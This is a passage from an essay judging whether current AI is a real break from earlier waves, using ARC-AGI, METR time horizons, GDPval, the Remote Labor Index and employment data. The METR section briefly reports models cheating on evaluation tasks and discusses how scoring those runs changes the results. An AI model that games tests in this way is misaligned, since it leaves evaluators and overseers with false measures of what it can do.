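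The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. This is essentially a 1960s method on a modern computer, so a score of 20 per cent would not show that anything had changed. The best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent in 2024, and in December of that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

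ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. More than 400 untrained people tried them, and a typical puzzle took about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first set. The best score in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, was 24 per cent. Commercial models, which had no such limit, scored a few per cent when the benchmark came out, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent.

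The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. This difference matters a great deal if intelligence is efficiency.

The high scores may also be partly due to practice. ARC Prize keeps the scored puzzles secret, but a developer can generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3, it found that the model's working referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them. This shows familiarity with the format, but does not show that the model had been trained on the secret puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes also testing whether a model that solves a puzzle can apply the same rule to closely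 related ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions. It must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that were too alike. Under their rule, two games were probably not distinct enough if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

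The designers withhold everything that GPS needed from its programmer, so GPS could not have started, and neither could an expert system.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the machine takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the first carries 1/15 of the marks and the fifth 5/15. A machine that completes only the first level, in four times the human number of actions, scores 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4 per cent.

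The best model in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. It failed the test, but the squared formula exaggerates the failure. To set the human standard, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that an average person can solve them all.

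Results changed within six months with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two main scores for the model. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal, at release | 55 hidden | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 55 hidden | 7.8% |
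| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 55 hidden | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 55 hidden | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own test | 25 public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | NVIDIA's | 25 public | 85.1% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden working between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, even when the testers set its reasoning to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

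The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models, because every model faces the same conditions. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain. The 99.9 per cent figure seems fair for judging what the whole system can do, because remembering what one was thinking a moment ago is not a hint about the game, and human players were allowed to do it.

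The gains from other harnesses are harder to accept as evidence of general ability. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes the system that raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent, but on public games, which are easier and which anyone can study while designing a harness. In the foundation's trials, a harness that researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0 on another. Such results partly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness, as the results of Evans's program partly reflected his.

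Astra's play does not look like blind search. On one of its adapter runs, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand on where objects were and what to do next. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

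This is the best evidence so far that a machine can work out an unfamiliar problem without instructions. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI had more than five months to train on similar games. Keeping the scored games secret limits the benefit of such practice but does not remove it. The games are also small, fixed and free of chance, which ARC Prize gives as a reason for not calling Astra AGI. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

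### Do reasoning models reason?

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models were much weaker than they looked. They used puzzles that they could make longer, including the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for ten discs. The models did well on short versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer ones, and giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

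Critics soon found problems with the experiment. For the largest puzzles, the full list of moves exceeded the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them. When a critic asked for a short program to print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one.

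The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but the limit on length does not explain all the failures, since a list of 1,023 moves would have fitted. Occasional mistakes are a more likely cause. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently, completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. People would also make mistakes, and they would use paper or write a program.

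GPS could have carried out such a procedure without error once someone had described the puzzle to it. Long, exact execution is therefore a poor measure of general ability, since the old programs did it better. The Apple result was a fair warning that a model can describe a method and still fail to carry it out. But it looks like a weak argument, after ARC-AGI-3, that these models only repeat patterns from their training.

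### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check and that is hard to guess. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98 per cent of a corrected version.

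The correction shows how fragile such benchmarks are. In June 2026 Epoch issued a second version after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch holds some back. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's involvement plausibly explains a rise from 5 to 98 per cent. However, a right answer is not a proof, and a model may reach the answer by a method that a mathematician would reject.

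SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, had more serious flaws. A model passes if its change satisfies a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 of the problems and discarded 68 per cent of them as unclear or unfairly marked, which led to a cleaner set of 500. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems from that set that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of these, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. A high score on such a set is hard to interpret, because leaked problems raise scores while faulty tests lower them.

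Testing a model on unsolved problems avoids the danger of leaked answers. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that every network of points and lines has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection. OpenAI posted the proof on its own website, which is good evidence that the company believes it but does not replace a check by outside specialists.

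In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. For those with one, someone has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. Mathematicians also have to judge which of the results are new and which matter. All this will take much longer than producing the manuscripts did.

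The present wave of AI differs from earlier ones in that a single model can work on problems across much of mathematics and also fill in a tax form. Proving a new theorem would not by itself set this wave apart, because earlier programs did that too. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. EQP was a symbolic program that searched for proofs from equations and could do nothing else.

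Astra soon lost its lead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had gained 5 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of both.

### Seeing

Success at ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that a model can interpret images, because a program can pass each frame to the model as a table of numbers. Models have done much worse on tests that use pictures. In 2024, researchers asked four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models averaged less than 60 per cent on these questions, which people find trivial.

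BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, has 388 questions on visual tasks that small children can do, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7 per cent, below the level of six-year-olds. The BabyVision paper suggests that models do badly where a picture is hard to put into words. A model can describe a tangle of lines as "several crossing curves", but that description leaves out where each line goes.

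These results are older than Astra, and scores on other tests have risen so quickly in 2026 that they are not a reliable guide to present limits. They still show how uneven the models' abilities were. Language models are good at naming the objects in an ordinary photograph, which the vision programs of the 1960s could not have done, but a simple program of that period could have followed a line.

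### Robots

Robots offer a harder test, because the problems in an ordinary home are not fixed. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company had trained it on examples from about 100 other homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robot could put dishes in a sink or straighten a bed, though it often failed. This is still a real difference from Shakey, which could not have done any of these tasks outside its prepared rooms.

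Products have lagged behind the research. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. The company planned to have human operators control NEO remotely for jobs it had not learned. In a demonstration for a journalist that month, a person controlled the robot throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

Factories are easier for robots than homes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. At that rate, it fails on 40 of every 1,000 parts, which a factory can pass to a worker. The parts and surroundings also vary far less than the contents of a kitchen. Artificial Analysis has begun testing how well language models understand,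 plan and act in the physical world, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 79. The test is a preview, and its makers are already adding harder tasks, so the score is a weak guide to what a robot could do in an unfamiliar house.

### The old lists rescored

The table shows which of the 1957 and 1964 forecasts had come true by late 2026, including those that came true later than predicted. It leaves out items on the 1964 list that were mostly about policy or society, such as voting by machine and a universal language.

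| Forecast | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Achieved in 1997 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Achieved for proof, on a generous view since 1996; people usually still choose the problem |
| Critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Partly achieved; listeners often cannot tell it from other music, but critics disagree about its value |
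| Most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Open |
| Machines handle the same range of problems as the human mind | None | Open |
| Sophisticated teaching machines in wide use | 1974–1979 | Achieved |
| Translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Achieved for widely used languages |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–1979 | Achieved; driverless trains have run since the early 1980s |
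| Office and service automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | Open |
| Automatic decision making in management | 1979 | Partly achieved, for routine decisions such as ordering stock |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Partly achieved; strong on written cases, with doctors still in charge |
| Robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Partly achieved, by single-purpose machines |
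| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Partly achieved |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Partly achieved, in some cities |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Open; implants help some paralysed people control a computer |

The verdict on IQ tests is the least certain. Present models can answer printed questions, as Gordon and Helmer required, but the scores mean little if the questions are public. In April 2025 a website that gives IQ tests to models reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a Mensa test available online, and about 20 points less on questions that had never been online. Newer models would probably do better on both. To show convincingly that a model scores above 150, a test would need unpublished questions, with enough very difficult ones to measure that level.

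Several of the successes, including Deep Blue, driverless trains and the program that proved the Robbins conjecture, needed no general intelligence. Translation, however, did need the broad knowledge that Bar-Hillel had described. The panel also expected household robots to be in wide use before a machine could score above 150 on an IQ test, but the machines of 2026 are much closer to achieving that score than to doing housework.

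## Tests on whole pieces of work

People are not usually paid to solve grid puzzles, so a machine's success on one is only indirect evidence that it can do paid work. Several researchers have therefore proposed judging machines by the jobs they could do, or by finished work that an employer or client might accept.

### Jobs and skills

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test instead. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs people are paid to do, and the share they could do acceptably would measure progress. His sample jobs included receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He wanted general systems that could learn these jobs, not a special machine for each one.

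This test defines the goal well, and it is close to what Simon forecast in 1960. It is less useful for tracking progress, because a machine that did nine-tenths of every job would score the same as one that did nothing. Nobody has run the test across a whole economy. Under a generous reading, driverless taxis in 2026 might pass in the cities where they operate, but no machine is close to replacing the roofer's helper.

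Stuart Elliott, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2018, suggested comparing machines with the full range of skills in the workforce. About 80 per cent of American workers worked in agriculture two centuries ago, and only a few per cent do now, but the economy adjusted because people could do the new jobs. In Elliott's view, AI will differ from past technologies if the remaining work requires skills that most people lack and could not learn in time.

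His example was literacy, which the OECD measures with a reading test that sorts adults into five levels. Someone at Level 3 can usually work out from a web page when an international call needs a particular dialling code. Someone at Level 4 can usually read short descriptions of books on genetically modified food and pick the one that criticises the arguments on both sides. In 2012, half of American adults were at Level 2 or below, and 12 per cent were at Level 4 or 5.

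Elliott asked 11 computer scientists which of the questions existing techniques could answer, allowing a year of development and up to $1 million. Their answers put machines at about Level 2, and three who also looked ten years ahead expected close to Level 3. The group thought machines could find keywords but could not fully understand a passage. Language models now easily answer questions like the one about the books, so machines have probably overtaken most of the workforce in reading. By Elliott's standard this is a real difference, but only in one skill. He left open how machines compare with people in other areas, including social skills as a whole. He thought computers could not win the trust of an angry customer, but that many people would also find this too difficult.

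The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025, extend the comparison to nine abilities, each with five levels. Experts rated the systems of late 2024 at Level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at Level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. These ratings are too old to describe the systems of late 2026, and there is no simple way to tell from nine ratings whether AI can do a particular job.

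Reading tests may also miss abilities that a machine lacks. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in a chapter for the OECD that people designed such tests to compare human beings with one another. The designers had no reason to test abilities that nearly everyone has.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a narrower measure that it can update with each new model. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

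1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at two hours and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from people who were testing the task.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
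3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, and METR chooses h and k to fit the results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The chance is 80 per cent when (t/h)ᵏ is ¼, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of three hours if k is 1, and of about 70 minutes if k is 0.6.

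The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50 per cent success rate applies across a range of tasks, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

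The table combines METR's estimates with figures from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Appeared | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
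| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026). Their values predate METR's correction of a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to about 20 per cent. In that analysis, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024.

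Some of the apparent acceleration may come from using human completion time as the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024.

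But this cannot explain the growth since February 2025, all of which was above the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 in about a year, doubling about every three months. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months.

### What the horizon leaves out

By 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure what the models could do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

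Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June METR gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 runs on tasks of one length, completing 50 honestly, cheating in 20 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 62.5 per cent if METR leaves those runs out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. With k at 0.6, shifting the whole curve so that success at that length rises from 50 to 70 per cent would make the horizon about four times as long.

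The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nearly all are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents and that few have penalties for mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because some programming work resembles these tasks. But METR accepts much of the criticism. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

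Time horizons can be very different in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them for several kinds of task and found that those for operating ordinary software through a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming, though they were growing at a similar rate. Results also depend on how the work is scored. In another METR study that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests in 38 per cent of attempts at 18 real programming tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without further work.

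In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds much shorter horizons on real work, and says that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. These figures are closer to evidence on task automation than any benchmark. But employees choose what to delegate, and if they give the models harder work as the models improve, the success rate will rise slowly even when progress is fast.

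METR has also tried to measure whether agents are cheap enough to compete with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person gives better value than an agent. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to cut the training time by 1 per cent, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. The expenditure horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

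### Two tests on paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI on the kind of work people had already done for pay, and people judge the results. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them from their own work. A model might have to draft a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later, using projects from freelancers.

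| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical results | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, games, building designs |
| Graders | professionals in the same occupation, who do not know which result is the machine's | three trained evaluators, who vote |
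| To pass | at least as good as the professional's result | a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the freelancer's |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |

The last row shows GPT-5 because it was tested on both benchmarks in 2025. The best scores at the time were 47.6 per cent on GDPval, for Claude Opus 4.1, and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, for the agent Manus. OpenAI reported GDPval scores of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75 per cent, or nine of 240 projects, around the turn of the year. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to the limits of systems in late 2026.

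Part of the gap comes from the kind of work. Language models do best with text and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require producing animation or 3D designs and checking how they look. The projects are also longer. In GDPval, a model gets clear instructions and the necessary files, and gives one answer. It does not have to find out what the client wants, which can be a large part of a professional's job.

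The scoring method probably matters too. A professional who compares two reports can prefer the machine's even if both have faults, whereas one missing room or corrupted file can make a building design worthless. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 85 per cent of the time, independently. It meets 17 on average, but it meets all 20 only about 4 per cent of the time. A judge who compares overall quality could rate that model highly, but a client who needs everything to work would nearly always reject its work.

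GDPval has weaknesses as evidence about automation. Its graders agreed with each other only about 71 per cent of the time, so a small lead means little. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing answers, they rated nearly 3 per cent as catastrophic, a category that included giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. Even one such mistake might be unacceptable to an employer who would accept many slightly weaker reports.

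### Reliability over many steps

Errors compound in a job with many steps, as they did in the long searches of the 1960s. If a machine gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a ten-step job only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To complete the job 95 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Marcus objects to METR's graph for a similar reason in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50 per cent success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance.

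Corrections change the result a great deal. Suppose that a check catches a share c of the mistakes, never rejects correct work, and gives the machine one more try whenever it finds a mistake. The chance of getting a step right becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95

| Share of mistakes caught | Chance per step | Chance for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 93% |
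| All | 99.75% | 98% |

This is one reason agents do well at programming, where they can run the code and read the error messages. In many other kinds of work, nobody finds out about a mistake until much later.

Retrying also helps less if the machine makes the same mistake each time. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate on one try is 50 per cent. Four tries with a perfect check would raise that rate to 94 per cent if every try were an independent coin toss. But retrying doesn't help with the third that it always fails, so the rate rises only to 65 per cent.

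A success rate of 50 per cent can still save labour if a person checks the result. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, checking the machine's version takes one hour, and the person has to redo all of it if it is wrong. At 50 per cent, the person spends 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours per task on average. At 80 per cent, the average is 2.6 hours. The employer saves work in both cases, but would save none if checking took as long as doing the task. The person also still needs the skill to do the task, so Marcus is right that 50 per cent is far short of task automation, although a model at that level can already affect how many people an employer needs.

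### Unpublished research questions

Open-ended research is hard to check because no program can mark the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personality-like traits of language models and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was working from.

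For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had access to the web but could not look up the original findings. One of the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the paper as a reviewer would.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering itself, reviewing the literature, repairing rented machines that kept crashing, and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected it to get stuck in errors it could not fix.

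Its judgement was much worse. In the study of traits it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study it tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal existed. The grader called this conclusion a huge leap. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

The agent also had other AI systems review its drafts. Its built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In terms of the calculation above, the agent caught many of its mistakes but did not fix them on the next try. The reviewer's accuracy is uncertain, since both papers were bad and it might reject good ones too.

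Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, nearly all the same problems appeared. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on this kind of research and how much consists of improving a known score, which agents already do well.

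METR's newer tests suggest the same thing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

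### How the earlier programs would have done

The published descriptions of the old programs make most of their results on these tests easy to guess.

| Test | Programs of the 1960s | Expert systems of the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test | No whole job | No whole job, though R1 did a large part of one |
| Adult literacy | Below Level 1 | Below Level 1 |
| METR's software tasks | Close to zero | Close to zero |
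| GDPval and Remote Labor Index | Could not use the instructions | Could not use the instructions |
| Unpublished research question | Fail | Fail, apart from rare results in one narrow field |
| Long, exact procedures | Pass | Pass |
| Cheaper than a person | Pass for calculation and record-keeping | Pass in a few cases, such as R1 |

A machine's ability to do long tasks is evidence that the present wave is different only if nobody has programmed the machine to do those tasks. A computer of the 1960s could calculate a spacecraft's path in minutes, while a person would have needed months to do the same arithmetic. METR does not count a thousand short problems as one long task, but this calculation would qualify as one, since each step depends on the one before. The old programs would fail METR's test because its tasks are varied and the instructions are in English.

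A single research success is no better a test than a single new theorem. In 1976 Meta-DENDRAL, a program that grew out of the Stanford work on molecules, produced new rules about how certain steroids break apart, and its creators published them in a chemistry journal. But chemists had chosen the problem and the terms the program could use to describe it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study started from a written question and set up their own experiments, which no earlier program could have done, though their papers were worse than the Meta-DENDRAL paper.

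## Signs in employment, productivity and investment

If AI is automating work on a large scale, the effects should eventually appear in figures for employment, output and spending. A test on freelance projects is less direct evidence, because a model can pass it without changing how many people any employer hires. Comparable economic figures exist for the 1960s and 1980s, so the earlier waves are easier to judge by these measures than by a modern benchmark.

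### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015) asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He thought the answer depended mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If information becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to labour.

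A simple model shows why the size of σ matters. Let X be the information input and L the amount of labour, which stays fixed at 1. Output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Information input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Information's share of income | Output if σ = 1.25 | Information's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 96 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | under 0.1% | about 42,000 | 94% |

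When σ is below 1, labour limits output, which can at most double however cheap computing gets, and nearly all the income goes to workers. When σ is above 1, information can substitute for workers, so output keeps growing and most of the income goes to information.

With labour fixed, output grows at information's share of income times the growth of X. If X grows by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity σ is 1.25, output growth rises from 5 per cent a year to over 9 per cent as information's share rises, even though the technology improves no faster. Growth also accelerated in Nordhaus's own simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, which used the same elasticity and the same 10 per cent.

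Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and the price of capital should fall faster. Capital should grow relative to output, and its share of income should approach 100 per cent. Computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Four of the six series had moved in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum (*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*). Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that the change would take about a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

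His data end before language models came into use. US output per hour has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 2019, compared with about 1.5 per cent between 2005 and 2019. The rise is consistent with automation, but growth is still below the 3 per cent of the 1960s, so it doesn't distinguish the present wave from that one. Growth that accelerated over many years would distinguish it, because neither earlier wave produced that. An economy could pass these tests only after machines had replaced people in much of its work, so failing them now is weak evidence about the next ten years.

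### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show a change sooner. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and measured employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

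They found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people therefore had about 19 per cent fewer jobs in the two most exposed groups than if employment there had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

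Few of these young people lost a job. Firms mostly hired fewer of them, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The effect on total employment is small so far. The exposed groups held about 57 per cent of the jobs in this age group, so the 21-point difference in growth amounts to about 12 per cent of the group's jobs. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1 per cent of all jobs in it.

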